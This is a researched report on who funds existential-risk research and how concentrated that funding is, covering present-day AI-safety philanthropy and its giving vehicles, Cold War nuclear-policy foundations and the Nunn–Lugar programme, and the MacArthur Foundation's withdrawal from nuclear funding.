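# Who has paid for existential-risk research, and how few funders it has depended on

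## How philanthropic money reaches research on catastrophic risks

Existential-risk research is the study of threats that could kill everyone or permanently cripple civilisation, and of ways to make them less likely. These threats include nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes and advanced artificial intelligence. It has been a distinct field for only about two decades, and a few foundations and rich individuals have paid for much of the work.

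A global catastrophic risk is a risk of severe harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity would recover. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. Congress limits the term "existential risk" to extinction in Title 6 of the U.S. Code (*Domestic Security*), while the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2002 and 2013 papers gave the field its standard definitions, defined it much more broadly. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) object that, under his original definition, humanity would have suffered an existential catastrophe if it lived sustainably for another billion years without major technological progress. The choice of definition affects funding because a donor who accepts Bostrom's may want to pay for different work from a donor who only wants to prevent mass death.

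Donors pay for university centres, think tanks that write policy proposals, independent research institutes, fellowships and advocacy. Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, is by far the largest funder of AI safety work. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes one of the funder's smaller programmes, which has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. The grants fund academic research, career support for people who want to enter the field, and "field-building", meaning events, networks and training for a young discipline. Some of that money supports effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to find where a donation does the most good.

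### Why governments and markets leave a gap

Protection from a pandemic or a nuclear war is a global public good. Nobody can exclude others from the benefit, so no company can charge for it. A government that pays for the research gains only its own citizens' share of the benefit, and most of the people it helps can't vote for it because they live abroad or haven't been born yet. Cari Tuna, who chairs Coefficient Giving, similarly said in *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, an interview with Stanford's philanthropy centre, PACS, that companies have very strong incentives to make AI more capable and no comparable incentive to ensure they deploy it safely.

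In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley argue that even a government that cared only about its living citizens would spend much more than governments do now. They start from the philosopher Toby Ord's estimates for the next hundred years: 10% for an AI catastrophe, 5% for full-scale nuclear war and 3% for an engineered pandemic. Together these give a risk of at least 17%, or about 1.85% per decade if the risk is constant. Shulman and Thornley count only events that kill at least 5 billion people, and the world population should stay below 9 billion until 2035. An average American therefore has about a 1% chance of dying in such an event within ten years, roughly ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

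Ord's figures are judgement calls, especially the one for AI. But the argument holds even if the risks are much lower than he estimates, because many of the cheaper precautions would still be worth their cost. If it holds, some of the shortfall must come from politics rather than from how the benefits are distributed. One possible cause, which the political scientist Daniel Drezner suggests in *Thinking About Thinking About Existential*, is that voters reward leaders who respond well to a crisis but rarely ask what would have happened without prevention, so a politician can hardly claim credit for preventing a disaster.

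### From a fortune to a giving vehicle

Large gifts often start as company shares, and American tax law gives donors a reason to give the shares themselves instead of cash. Suppose a founder holds shares that cost her $100,000 and are now worth $500,000. If she sells them, she owes tax on the $400,000 gain, which at the top federal rate of 20% is $80,000. That leaves her $420,000 to give. If she gives the shares to a public charity, the charity can sell them tax-free and keep the whole $500,000. She also deducts $500,000 from her taxable income, although she paid only $100,000 for the shares. The two values come from an example of a land gift in ThinkAdvisor's *How does the character of property donated to charity* (2024), and long-held shares get the same treatment, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Can an individual deduct the fair market value of appreciated real estate* (2024).

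The Congressional Research Service's *Donor-Advised Funds (DAFs)* (2022) explains that in any one year a donor can deduct gifts of appreciated property only up to 30% of her income if they go to a public charity, or 20% if they go to a private foundation. The founder would need an income of about $1.7 million to use her whole deduction within the year, or $2.5 million if she gave to a foundation. Founders can be very rich on paper but have modest incomes. For them, avoiding tax on the gain may be worth more than the deduction, because their income doesn't limit that benefit.

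Congress trimmed the benefit from 2026, and *Changes to Charitable Giving Under the One Big Beautiful Bill Act* (Kraschel and York, 2025) summarises the changes. According to CASE, an association of university fundraisers, donors can now deduct only what they give above 0.5% of their income, and those in the top bracket save at most 35 cents per dollar deducted. The founder still saves up to $175,000. She would have kept $420,000 by selling, so her $500,000 gift leaves her with about $245,000 less to spend.

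The founder gets no deduction for giving to an individual, a group whose purpose is lobbying or most foreign organisations, according to the IRS's *Publication 526 (2025), Charitable Contributions* (2025). Because the field has many independent researchers and many institutes outside the United States, donors tend to give to an American charity first and let it handle the paperwork of paying individuals and foreigners. Until the founder signs the shares over, she can stop the gift by not acting, and a crash in the share price can also stop it. Afterwards she cannot take the shares back, and how much control she keeps depends on the vehicle she chose.

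A private foundation is a charity that one donor or family usually funds and often runs. Its board decides on grants. The foundation must pay out about 5% of its assets each year or owe a penalty of 30% of any shortfall, according to the Council on Foundations' *Calculating the Five Percent Payout*. Less than 5% may reach working charities, because foundations can count some of their running costs towards the minimum. They can also count money they move into a donor-advised fund, according to Ohio State News' *US regulators scramble to catch up with boom in donor-advised funds*.

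A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity, called the sponsor. The donor takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants later, with no deadline. The sponsor has the legal power to decide, though the Congressional Research Service reports general agreement that sponsors follow the donor's recommendation with few exceptions. Defenders of these funds cite their high average payout, which was 23.8% of assets in the 2020 financial year. But in a study of 2,600 accounts at Michigan community foundations, 35% paid out nothing in 2020. Neither that study nor a similar one covered the national sponsors, which hold most of the assets, so nobody knows how typical the 35% is.

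Because a limited liability company is not a charity, its owner gets no tax deduction for moving money into it. But the owner doesn't have to pay out a minimum amount, and can use the company to invest in businesses or pay for lobbying as well as make grants. The most generous donors increasingly combine these companies with foundations and donor-advised funds, according to Bridgespan (2024), a consultancy for non-profits.

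Donors who do not want to choose grants themselves can hire an adviser or join a pooled fund, where staff allocate several donors' money together. The Astralis Foundation in Britain is one such fund. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest by a small funding platform, reports that Astralis has well over a dozen donors, none of them dominant, and refuses money from the major AI companies. Unusually for this field, no single donor can close the fund by leaving.

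### Who decides, and who can still say no

A grant from Coefficient Giving involves several organizations. Most of Coefficient Giving's budget comes from Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. Their private foundation, Good Ventures, has no staff. Employees of a limited company, Coefficient Giving LLC, investigate and recommend grants, and Tuna, Moskovitz, Elie Hassenfeld and Alexander Berger sit on its board, according to Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure*. Other entities pay the grants. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions (Institutions)* lists the usual ones: donor-advised funds at two large sponsors, the Good Ventures Foundation, and an "Action Fund", a type of non-profit that has more freedom to lobby than a charity.

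Outside payers run their own legal checks and can refuse a grant, but they rarely do. Over 99% of the grants Coefficient Giving has recommended have ultimately gone through, and when one fails, Coefficient says it almost always has another way to pay. Projects are much more likely to miss out on funding at an earlier stage. Manifund notes that Coefficient usually finds its AI safety grants through its own research rather than through applications, so an institute can go without funding even though nobody turned it down. Donors also have authority over the staff. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* described Tuna and Moskovitz as the source of most of the money for its grants and operating costs. Tuna told Stanford PACS that other donors supplied over $200 million in 2025, out of a total of more than $1 billion.

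An American charity normally has to show that at least a third of its contributions come from the public, or the tax authorities may reclassify it as a private foundation. Grants from Coefficient's donor-advised funds count as public support in this test, but grants from the Good Ventures Foundation do not. An institute funded almost entirely by one couple can therefore pass the test if their money comes through the donor-advised funds.

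Funders can withdraw grants even after announcing them. On 3 October 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn set up to support work on the long-term future, withdrew a recommendation it had announced three days earlier. It objected to public statements by the researcher who was to receive the money, though it had already paid him an earlier advance. Grantees can also lose money they have already received. If the donor turns out to have been insolvent or to have obtained the money by fraud, creditors can sue for its return, which is known as a clawback.

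### What the recipient may do with the money

General support is a grant that the recipient can spend as it likes. A restricted grant pays for a named project, usually up to a fixed end date. Coefficient Giving expects grantees with restricted money left at the end to request an extension or return it. Its restricted grants can cover rent, accounting and other overheads only up to 10% of direct costs at universities and typically 15% elsewhere. A director with general support can move staff from a failing project to a better one, or save for a bad year. A director with only restricted grants needs permission to move staff between projects and mostly cannot save.

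Some funders give money to an intermediary or an individual who then chooses the final recipients, a practice called regranting. BlueDot Impact, a training organisation, received a three-year general support grant of $25.6 million from Coefficient in 2025. By November 2026 it had made 1,276 grants totalling $9.15 million, according to Manifund. The Survival and Flourishing Fund gives around 40 individuals budgets of roughly $400,000 to $500,000 each, from which they can approve quick grants outside its main rounds.

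The case for regranting is that it is fast and reaches people whom a large funder has not noticed yet. Manifund's *Regranting in 2026* (2026) cites $143,000 that four people gave in August 2023 to start Timaeus, a research group. Timaeus later merged into an organisation called Resolution, which received $160 million from Coefficient. Manifund picked this striking example for a fundraising appeal, and a single success is little evidence of how the average regrant turns out. Regranting also lets more people choose grants without adding sources of money, so one donor can still end a programme even if forty people choose its grants.

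### How long the money lasts

An endowment is a pool of investments that its owner plans to keep, spending only about what it earns. The alternative is to spend down, or give everything away by some date. With $1 billion and a return of 5% a year after inflation, a foundation could give $50 million a year forever, or about $130 million a year if it wanted to finish in ten years. Tuna told Stanford PACS that she and Moskovitz are approaching a spend-down rate. Spending down is the sensible choice for a donor who thinks the dangerous years are close, but their grantees should expect the money to end even if nothing goes wrong.

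Announcements can also cause confusion because money promised may not yet have been paid. The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in the AI company OpenAI, had announced $815 million in commitments across all its programmes by late September 2026. It had approved agreements for more than $750 million and paid out nearly $200 million, according to reporting that Manifund relays. A newspaper could report any of these figures as what the foundation "gave". Commitments also cover different periods. The German investor Jan Beckers committed €50 million to AI safety over three to seven years, or about €7 million to €17 million a year. Some commitments lapse. The Navigation Fund once announced $20 million a year for AI safety, but the money seems never to have arrived, and the pledge is no longer on its website.

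### What grant records leave out

Estimates of this funding rely mainly on what funders choose to publish. According to Open Philanthropy's *Our process for publishing grant pages*, the organisation published almost all of its grants but withheld some to protect grantees from hostile governments, to avoid helping their political opponents, or to respect a grantee's wish for privacy. Since 2023 it has also omitted most individuals' names.

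A database that includes "almost all" grants by number can still omit much of their value. When Manifund checked Coefficient's public database in autumn 2026, it did not find the $160 million grant to Resolution, announced that July, or a grant of more than $70 million to Redwood Research, an AI safety laboratory. Published totals also change. Coefficient's 2025 total for its Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities fund fell from $97.0 million to $85.0 million within a few weeks that autumn, apparently because someone had re-dated or reclassified grants, while newly published, back-dated grants raised other totals. The public database for the Long-Term Future Fund, a pooled fund that grew out of effective altruism, is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million, or about 14% of everything the fund paid out.

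Sites that combine several funders' records have these gaps too. The *EA Grants Database*, for example, is a website whose author updates it with a script that collects what funders have already published. Donor-advised funds are even less transparent. In an essay excerpted on TaxProf Blog, the researcher Helen Flannery points out that sponsors report their grantees only in aggregate and don't have to name their major donors. Flannery and Mittendorf (2025), in *Are Donor-Advised Funds Facilitating Opaque Giving to Politically Engaged Charities?*, found plenty of information about the money that enters such funds but rather little about what it ends up supporting.

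Regranting can instead lead to overcounting, because the same dollar can appear twice. Coefficient's $25.6 million to BlueDot is on one list, and BlueDot's $9.15 million in grants is on another. BlueDot has raised $71 million, and general support isn't tied to specific spending, so an outsider cannot tell how much of the $9.15 million came from Coefficient's money. Manifund judges that such repeats do not change the overall totals much, which seems right while the largest funder gives several times as much as the next.

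Listing grants by fund can hide how few people the field depends on. In the Survival and Flourishing Fund's main round of 2026, Moskovitz supplied $29 million of the $63 million recommended. A table sorted by fund would credit his share to a separate organisation and make the field's money look more widely spread than it is. Measuring concentration therefore requires tracing each dollar to the person who first gave it, which the published records often do not allow.

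## Cold War foundations and the making of nuclear expertise

In the early Cold War, the American government paid for much of the study of nuclear war. The Army Air Forces set up the RAND Corporation, a research institute, in 1946. Academics who moved between RAND and their universities worked out much of the theory of deterrence, the idea that a country can prevent an attack by showing that it would retaliate. Anyone who wanted to develop comparable expertise and use it to challenge official policy needed another source of money. Private donors began to provide it in the 1950s, and by the early 1990s the university centres, fellowships and meetings they funded had produced a profession of civilian nuclear experts, two of whom later ran the Pentagon.

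### Cyrus Eaton and the Pugwash conferences

Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-born industrialist, was one of the first of these donors. In the mid-1950s a group of scientists wanted to bring together colleagues from both sides of the Iron Curtain for informal talks on nuclear disarmament. They wrote to wealthy people in several countries and got mostly refusals and small cheques, as Karnofsky recounts in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (2019), a post for Open Philanthropy. Eventually Eaton and the Greek shipowner Aristotle Onassis offered to pay, and each wanted to choose the location. The scientists accepted Eaton's offer and met in 1957 at his chosen location, Pugwash, a resort town in Nova Scotia where he kept a lodge.

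Eaton soon became an embarrassment. He was on friendly terms with the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev and accepted the Lenin Peace Prize in 1960, which gave anticommunists a reason to attack the Pugwash conferences. He also enjoyed publicity and wanted to speak at the meetings. The scientists grumbled but were slow to give up his money, and after they broke with him they struggled to replace it. The American branch of Pugwash estimated in 1963 that it needed $50,000 a year, or about $410,000 in 2019 prices, but in most years it had about half that. The Ford Foundation, then the largest in the country, eased the shortage in 1965 and 1966, at one point giving about $20,000 a year.

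Pugwash may have achieved a great deal with so little money. People closely involved in negotiating the 1963 treaty that banned all but underground nuclear tests, and the 1972 treaty that limited missile defences, directly credited the conferences. But participants tend to remember their own meetings as important, and Karnofsky notes that he had not seen a detailed case for the claim. He also doubts that donors could find such a bargain now, since he finds it hard to imagine leading scientists failing to raise $500,000 a year for a project like this.

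### Ford pays for university centres

Ford's larger contribution was to universities. McGeorge Bundy, a former Harvard dean and national security adviser to President Kennedy, ran the foundation from 1966 to 1979. He and Paul Doty, a Harvard chemist who had attended the first Pugwash conference, worried that nobody would replace the arms-control experts of the Second World War generation. Bundy made the problem a personal priority and bypassed Ford's normal procedures to deal with it.

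In March 1973 the Ford Foundation's board set aside $4.5 million for research and teaching on arms control. Harvard, the old university of Ford's president, got $3 million of it and opened a Center for Science and International Affairs. The center paid for eleven fellows in its first year and more than 400 over the next quarter of a century. Cornell received $400,000 over five years, and Ford also supported MIT, Stanford and the Graduate Institute of International Studies in Geneva. Ford's well-connected president therefore did much to decide which universities would train the next generation of arms-control specialists.

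Ford also tried to ensure that the work would continue after its own interest ended. In 1978 it gave Cornell a $500,000 endowment for its Peace Studies Program, on condition that the university add $250,000. Cornell also promised the programme a yearly sum from its own budget, starting at $30,000 and rising over time, but never paid it. In 1983 a Cornell vice-president warned in a memo that the university might also be behind on a separate promise to raise more endowment. By then Ford's five-year grants had ended, and Ford had little leverage over Cornell.

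Some of the money went to campaigners. Ford and two Rockefeller family funds spent about $7 million building up anti-nuclear groups between 1974 and 1982, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Give Peace a Grant*, which gives no source for the figure.

### The surge of the 1980s

Giving rose steeply after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. His administration rapidly built up American weapons while some of its members talked about fighting a "limited" nuclear war, which alarmed foundation staff. By the middle of the decade, at least 74 private foundations were funding work on preventing war, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Grants grow, but most schools pay for peace studies themselves* (January 1986). Their grants totaled $52 million in 1984, up more than 200% in two years, which puts the 1982 total at about $17 million or less. The 1984 total was still less than 1% of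 what American foundations gave to all causes.

A few funders probably supplied most of the nuclear funding. The Monitor's reporter identified the MacArthur Foundation as the largest donor in international security. Pasic's *Foundations In Security* reports that the top ten funders gave three-quarters of all grant money in the wider category of international affairs. These figures cover more subjects than nuclear war, so they give only a rough idea of how concentrated nuclear funding was.

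The Chicago-based MacArthur Foundation was a newcomer. It had made some grants on peace and security since 1970 but set up a formal programme only in 1984. The foundation's *Four Decades in Pursuit of a More Peaceful World* attributes the decision largely to one board member, Jerome Wiesner, who had been science adviser to Presidents Kennedy and Johnson. Wiesner recruited Ruth Adams, a veteran of the Pugwash conferences, as the first director. She started with a $25 million programme, according to The Harvard Crimson's *International Studies Gets Funding Lift*. Over seven years she helped give out $133 million to 655 recipients. The average of about $19 million a year is more than a third of what the Monitor's 74 foundations together gave in 1984.

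Kennette Benedict, who directed the programme from 1987, recalls in MacArthur Foundation's *Reflecting on the Origins and Successes of Our Nuclear Grantmaking* that many young people avoided security studies after the Vietnam War because they were fed up with American policy. With few newcomers, the field was stuck in one way of thinking about deterrence. MacArthur therefore paid for fellowships at major universities, for scholars elsewhere, and for individual journalists, activists and independent analysts. One less conventional grant sent American scientists and environmentalists aboard a Soviet warship carrying cruise missiles, where they took measurements jointly with Soviet colleagues. Another, for $300,000 in 1986, paid for research and legal help on government secrecy about nuclear war, according to MacArthur Foundation's grant page *Center for National Security Studies*.

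The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a foundation set up by the steel magnate Andrew Carnegie in 1911, had entered the field a year before MacArthur. David Hamburg, a psychiatrist who had helped organise a 1978 Pugwash meeting on preventing crises, became its president in 1982 and started a programme called Avoiding Nuclear War in 1983. According to the corporation's *Investments in Nuclear Security* (2012), the programme funded arms-control research and contacts between Americans and Soviets, and strengthened American institutions that worked on both.

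Sally Lilienthal's Ploughshares Fund worked on a much smaller scale. Lilienthal, a San Francisco sculptor who had served on the national board of Amnesty International, had left money in her will to a local foundation. In the oral history *Funding Prevention of Nuclear War* (1989), she recalls realising that the foundation's board might not spend the money on preventing nuclear war, and she knew of no other organisation she could trust to do so. Her friends suggested paying a consultant $40,000 to study whether a new fund could work, but she decided that no consultant could know because nobody had tried it. She and her friends planned the fund in 1979 and 1980, and Philanthropy Roundtable dates its start to 1981.

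Ploughshares raised its money from many donors rather than a single fortune. In its first year it had 62 donors and made $150,000 in grants. In 1984–85, 950 donors gave $625,672, which went to 86 recipients, about $7,300 each on average. As a public charity, it could spend up to a fifth of its budget on lobbying, which a private foundation couldn't do. But the 950 donors gave little more than 1% of the Monitor's total for 1984, so even a successful fund of this kind could not have replaced MacArthur or Carnegie.

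Research on the effects of nuclear war also reached the public in these years. At a conference in Washington in 1983, the astronomer Carl Sagan and his colleagues presented calculations that smoke from burning cities would block sunlight and cool the Earth enough to ruin harvests far from the fighting, an effect that became known as nuclear winter. This was research on a global catastrophe in the modern sense, because it dealt with people in countries that no bomb would hit. In an article about foundation money, the Monitor's reporter cited the nuclear-winter controversy as a prominent example of scholarship from this period reaching public debate, but named neither the donors nor the sums, so the example is weak evidence of what private funding contributed.

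### From a Harvard study to the Nunn–Lugar programme

The best-documented claim that this money changed government policy concerns the Soviet Nuclear Threat Reduction Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and dismantle weapons in the collapsing Soviet Union. People usually call the programme Nunn–Lugar, after its Senate sponsors. The historian Benjamin Soskis examined its origins in *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013), relying mainly on participants' recollections, foundation reports, a doctoral dissertation and a National Defense University case study. Open Philanthropy commissioned the report as one of several on past philanthropy, and its *History of Philanthropy* lists it as a literature review, not a full case study.

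In August 1991 a coup against the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev failed. Soon afterwards Sam Nunn, the Democrat who chaired the Senate Armed Services Committee, attended an Aspen Institute conference in Budapest and went on to Moscow, where he met Gorbachev. He came home convinced that the United States had to help keep Soviet weapons under central control. He and Les Aspin, his counterpart in the House, proposed a package of humanitarian aid and help with storing and dismantling weapons. The White House gave it little support, and many in Congress saw it as foreign aid to an old enemy. Nunn and Aspin withdrew it on 13 November.

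Meanwhile, a group of scholars had been working on the same problem with foundation money. In 1989 MacArthur gave $5 million over five years to the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. With additional support from Carnegie, Brookings formed a consortium with Harvard, Stanford and others to study "cooperative security", in which rival powers reduce danger by securing and shrinking their arsenals together. Ashton Carter led the Harvard team at the centre that Ford had started in 1973. His team's *Soviet Nuclear Fission* described how control of the Soviet arsenal could break down if the country did, and proposed an American programme to help.

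On 19 November, six days after Nunn and Aspin gave up, Hamburg brought Carter to meet Nunn and Richard Lugar, a Republican senator. William Perry of Stanford and John Steinbruner of Brookings came too. Carter explained his findings, then stayed behind with three Senate aides to draft a bill. Two days later he gave the same briefing to 16 senators over breakfast. The Senate passed the bill by 86 votes to 8, with $500 million from the Pentagon's budget. The accounts Soskis collected date the vote to either 25 or 28 November, but the 25th is much more likely because the 28th was Thanksgiving. President Bush signed the bill on 12 December, two weeks before the Soviet Union ceased to exist.

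Foundations have claimed a good deal of credit for this. MacArthur says its grantees supplied many of the ideas behind the act. According to Open Philanthropy's (2014) notes of a conversation with Carl Robichaud, then a programme officer at Carnegie, the programme began outside government, based largely on research and pilot projects that MacArthur, Carnegie and Ford had funded.

Nobody can isolate the effect of Carter's briefing on the Senate, because other things changed in the same few weeks. Congress rejected the first bill, senators heard the briefing, and within two weeks several of them had changed their minds. Nunn and Lugar said they had never seen the Senate reverse itself so abruptly. But the new bill also had a Republican sponsor and a narrower focus on weapons, and four Soviet visitors had come to Washington to ask for help. One of them, the deputy minister for atomic energy,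 told senators that his country lacked the facilities and money to store and dismantle its warheads. Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the act.

Nunn had also been worried about Soviet weapons before he saw the study, and his staff were already working on a similar plan. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed a comparable bill without the study, though almost certainly not as fast. I see no reason in the record to doubt this.

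The speed may have mattered most, because the Soviet state was about to break up and leave its weapons in four countries instead of one. Soskis could not establish how much of the Harvard study went into the bill, or whether Carter's team could have done the work with its university's money alone. He also found little detail on what a decade of grants had done for the field as a whole. Those grants may have had a larger effect than the study, because Carter and Perry had often met Nunn and Lugar at Carnegie's meetings during the 1980s, and the senators already knew whom to trust when the crisis came. Soskis quotes a warning from a case study that it would be a gross oversimplification to trace the act directly to the grants.

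The size of the benefit is also uncertain. By Lugar's count, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads by December 2009. Benedict credited this work with a much larger reduction, the fall in the world's arsenals from 68,000 warheads to about 12,700. Lugar's figure is only about 14% of that fall, and arms-control treaties and cuts to the American arsenal account for much of the rest. Carnegie Corporation of New York (2010) acknowledged in its own account of the period that some analysts think people exaggerated the danger of unpaid Soviet scientists selling their secrets.

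Carnegie kept making grants after the act passed. In March 1992 it helped pay for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine with Hamburg, Carter and Perry. Congress widened the programme afterwards. Perry became secretary of defence in 1994. Carter took charge of Nunn–Lugar as an assistant secretary and became secretary of defence in 2015.

### Experts or movements

Critics at the time objected that foundations were paying too many people like Carter and Perry. A survey by the Forum Institute, a Washington organisation, found that almost three-quarters of the foundation money went to think tanks and similar recipients, and the rest went to public information, citizen diplomacy and related work. A former foundation official complained to the Monitor of an "elite policymaking mentality". George Lopez, who ran an undergraduate peace programme at Earlham College in Indiana,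 said that eight out of ten such programmes had no outside funding.

Lilienthal thought the big grants were also wasteful. She recalled MacArthur giving about a dozen universities some $250,000 each without planning, and said the University of California still hadn't worked out what to do with its share. The university had sounded more confident when it received $300,000 over three years. The institute's director promised in UCSD's *The Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation has been awarded a grant* (1985) to use the money to build links with other institutions, including some abroad.

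Supporters of disarmament also had a political objection. Arms control limits weapons rather than eliminating them, and through the 1970s the superpowers signed arms-control agreements while continuing to build up their arsenals. Disarmament supporters therefore thought a foundation that funded only arms-control experts was helping governments manage the arms race. Foundation officials gave them some grounds for suspicion, as when Arthur Singer of the Sloan Foundation told the Monitor that his colleagues did not consider themselves part of the peace movement.

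In the foundations' defense, the movements did get money. If think tanks took almost three-quarters of the $52 million, at least $13 million was left for everyone else. The John Merck Fund's *Disarmament Grantmaking* describes the fund's support for the institute of Randall Forsberg, who helped found the campaign for a freeze on new nuclear weapons. Lopez, whose complaint had appeared in the Monitor, later praised MacArthur for funding activists, including the people who created and led the freeze campaign. By then he had received MacArthur money himself, and his praise appeared in an article that the foundation published.

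Some foundations also shifted toward funding journalism. Fritz Mosher of Carnegie said that after giving so much to scholars, its staff had to ask who would listen to those scholars. Carnegie then funded *Nuclear Times*, a magazine critical of the weapons industry, to explain the research to ordinary readers. MacArthur paid for two new correspondents at National Public Radio.

Nunn–Lugar is the stronger argument for funding experts, because they drafted the bill with Senate aides in an afternoon, which a mass movement could hardly have done. But the historian Lawrence Wittner, whose work Karnofsky cites, argues that the antinuclear movement heavily influenced Gorbachev. Without Gorbachev's reforms, the senators would have had no Soviet partner to help. Pugwash scientists also advised Gorbachev, which supports the case for funding experts. No one has shown whether grants to experts or to movements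 did more per dollar.

Both kinds of funding became harder to get after the Cold War ended. Pasic cites a survey showing that grants for peace and security fell while foundations' overall giving rose. Ford turned towards domestic social justice and education, which left the experts it had helped to train more dependent on Carnegie and MacArthur. MacArthur ended its nuclear programme in 2023.

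## The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear funding

When Julia Stasch became president of the MacArthur Foundation in 2014, the foundation had been paying for nuclear policy work for three decades and had 18 programmes on its website. She wanted fewer, and from 2015 the foundation concentrated on four "Big Bets", large programmes with an end date that aimed to transform a field rather than sustain it. The nuclear programme continued as one of these, with a target to meet before it ended. The others dealt with climate change, American criminal justice and Nigeria. By the time Stasch left in 2019, the foundation was winding down 13 other areas of work, according to Inside Philanthropy's *After More Than $1 Billion in Funding, MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down*.

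### A bet on nuclear material

A nuclear weapon needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium. Governments had cut their arsenals steeply since the Cold War, to nearly 16,000 weapons by 2015, but had not reduced their stocks of these materials to match. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* web page, the material could fuel tens of thousands more weapons. The Big Bet aimed to end production of the materials and eliminate the stocks everywhere.

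Under the plan, grantees would write policy proposals, bring together officials and experts from rival countries, and strengthen the organisations in the field. By 2025 their work would help to produce a more stable "nuclear regime", meaning the treaties, institutions and habits through which governments manage nuclear risk. This stability would allow countries to negotiate an agreement on weapons-usable material by 2030. ORS Impact, in its *2020 Evaluation & Learning Synthesis* (2020), counted 228 grants to 88 organisations between October 2014 and June 2020, worth $100.8 million, an average of about $440,000 each.

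The board approved the plan in December 2015, near the end of a series of international summits at which many countries had reduced or given up their nuclear material. Donald Trump won the presidency a year later. The board responded in 2017 by putting more money into defending existing agreements, and the programme stopped funding work on security between India and Pakistan. The programme did not significantly change the outcomes it expected, so it still needed major progress to succeed, even though more of its grantees were now working to prevent setbacks.

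### The evaluation and the decision to leave

ORS Impact, a Seattle consultancy, had been evaluating the programme since 2017. It classed the grantees' achievements as palliative (slowing a decline), stabilising (halting it) or transformative (bringing an improvement). Most of those in diplomacy and Congress were palliative or stabilising. Grantees had kept governments talking and produced many credible proposals, but over the same years the United States withdrew from the Iran nuclear deal and two arms-control treaties. ORS judged the nuclear regime considerably weaker in 2020 than in 2015.

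Grantees made more progress on the material itself. They contributed to the closure of a plutonium facility in South Carolina and to a decision to fund research on running American submarines on uranium unsuitable for weapons. They also worked on Japan's surplus plutonium and on long-term storage in Finland. This work did not bring a global agreement much closer. Talks on a treaty to end production had stalled, and ORS doubted that the grantees were well placed to restart them.

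ORS therefore saw no clear "line of sight" to a stable regime by 2025 or an agreement by 2030, unless conditions improved and MacArthur changed its strategy. It could not tell how much of the problem came from the politics of the time, gaps in its own data or the logic of the plan. It also listed remaining opportunities, such as disposing of surplus American and Russian material and writing safeguards for new types of reactor. When the MacArthur Foundation published the findings, it warned that ORS had not set out to assess the wider nuclear field and that applying them more broadly would be a misuse of the report. The evaluation was a good reason to abandon the two targets but a much weaker reason to leave the field, because ORS had not asked whether different nuclear grants would do more good.

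MacArthur decided at the end of 2020 to leave nuclear funding, according to Kalionzes and Schlater, two of the programme's senior officers. Staff emailed the grantees in February 2021, the same month the foundation published the evaluation. Some later accounts date the announcement to that summer, probably because Politico reported on it in July. John Tierney, who runs the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation, told Inside Philanthropy that he didn't think anyone he knew in the field had expected the withdrawal.

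The foundation based its explanation on the evaluation. Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater wrote that staff could not see how to reach the programme's ambitious goals in the time allowed. MacArthur's website also describes the exit as the end of a time-limited strategy. That is true but incomplete, because the programme ended earlier than originally planned, according to a footnote in the MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* (2024).

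Joan Rohlfing, who was president of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that had been one of MacArthur's largest nuclear grantees, offered another explanation. She thought the exit had much to do with changes in the foundation's leadership and staff. John Palfrey had succeeded Stasch as president and was reviewing the foundation's priorities. In her view, its leaders and board knew less about nuclear weapons than their predecessors had during the Cold War. Emma Belcher, who had led the nuclear programme for nearly a decade, left in 2020 to run the Ploughshares Fund. By the middle of that year, Rohlfing said, nobody at MacArthur was left to champion nuclear work, and the foundation chose to fund climate and social justice instead. She stressed that she could not speak for MacArthur, and her own organisation had lost a major funder.

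These accounts are compatible. The evaluation explains why MacArthur gave up on its targets, and the lack of a champion would explain why it didn't set new ones. Rohlfing complained that the foundation never explained why it didn't set new targets. Palfrey's general defence was that a foundation which never ends programmes can't take on new grantees. All four Big Bets were due to end by 2026, so the nuclear programme would not have lasted much longer in its existing form. But Palfrey told Inside Philanthropy that he expected MacArthur to keep working on climate and on peace and security under different strategies, which suggests he did not think grants in the field were futile.

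Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, objected to the original target. He said that experts and officials have been trying to end the production of weapons material since the 1960s, and that it can be unrealistic to expect a breakthrough within five or ten years. If he is right, MacArthur made its mistake in 2015, when it set a deadline that ordinary progress in this field was bound to miss.

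### The capstone grants

MacArthur ended its nuclear funding gradually, with 52 final grants worth about $30 million that it called a capstone. The largest part, $12.8 million, gave ten core organisations flexible support. Another $5.5 million went to bringing in people from a wider range of backgrounds, $4.3 million to research that questioned the theory of deterrence, and $3.1 million to the security risks of building more nuclear power stations to limit climate change. Staff approved the last grants in June 2022, the last payments went out at the end of 2023, and the last projects ended in mid-2024.

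The foundation left generously, giving grantees almost three years' notice and letting many spend the money as they liked. Chang and colleagues describe one organisation that used its award to secure matching funds from an individual donor, and another that proposed to start an endowment for a permanent fellowship.

MacArthur had ORS evaluate the capstone too. Between December 2022 and July 2024 the evaluators held 62 interviews, about half of them with grantees. They gave the support for core organisations the top mark on their scale, "good progress", because all ten had taken steps to raise money. But slightly fewer than half had found any replacement funding, and most of the ten, with or without it, worried about carrying on as before. A couple thought their organisation or the whole field was in crisis, and a couple felt confident. They were speaking to an evaluator their funder had hired,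 so their private views may have been gloomier.

MacArthur was also paying to recruit people into the field while its own departure made jobs there scarcer. A few grantees observed that women and people of colour who had recently entered the field were the first to leave, because of limited funding and poor working conditions.

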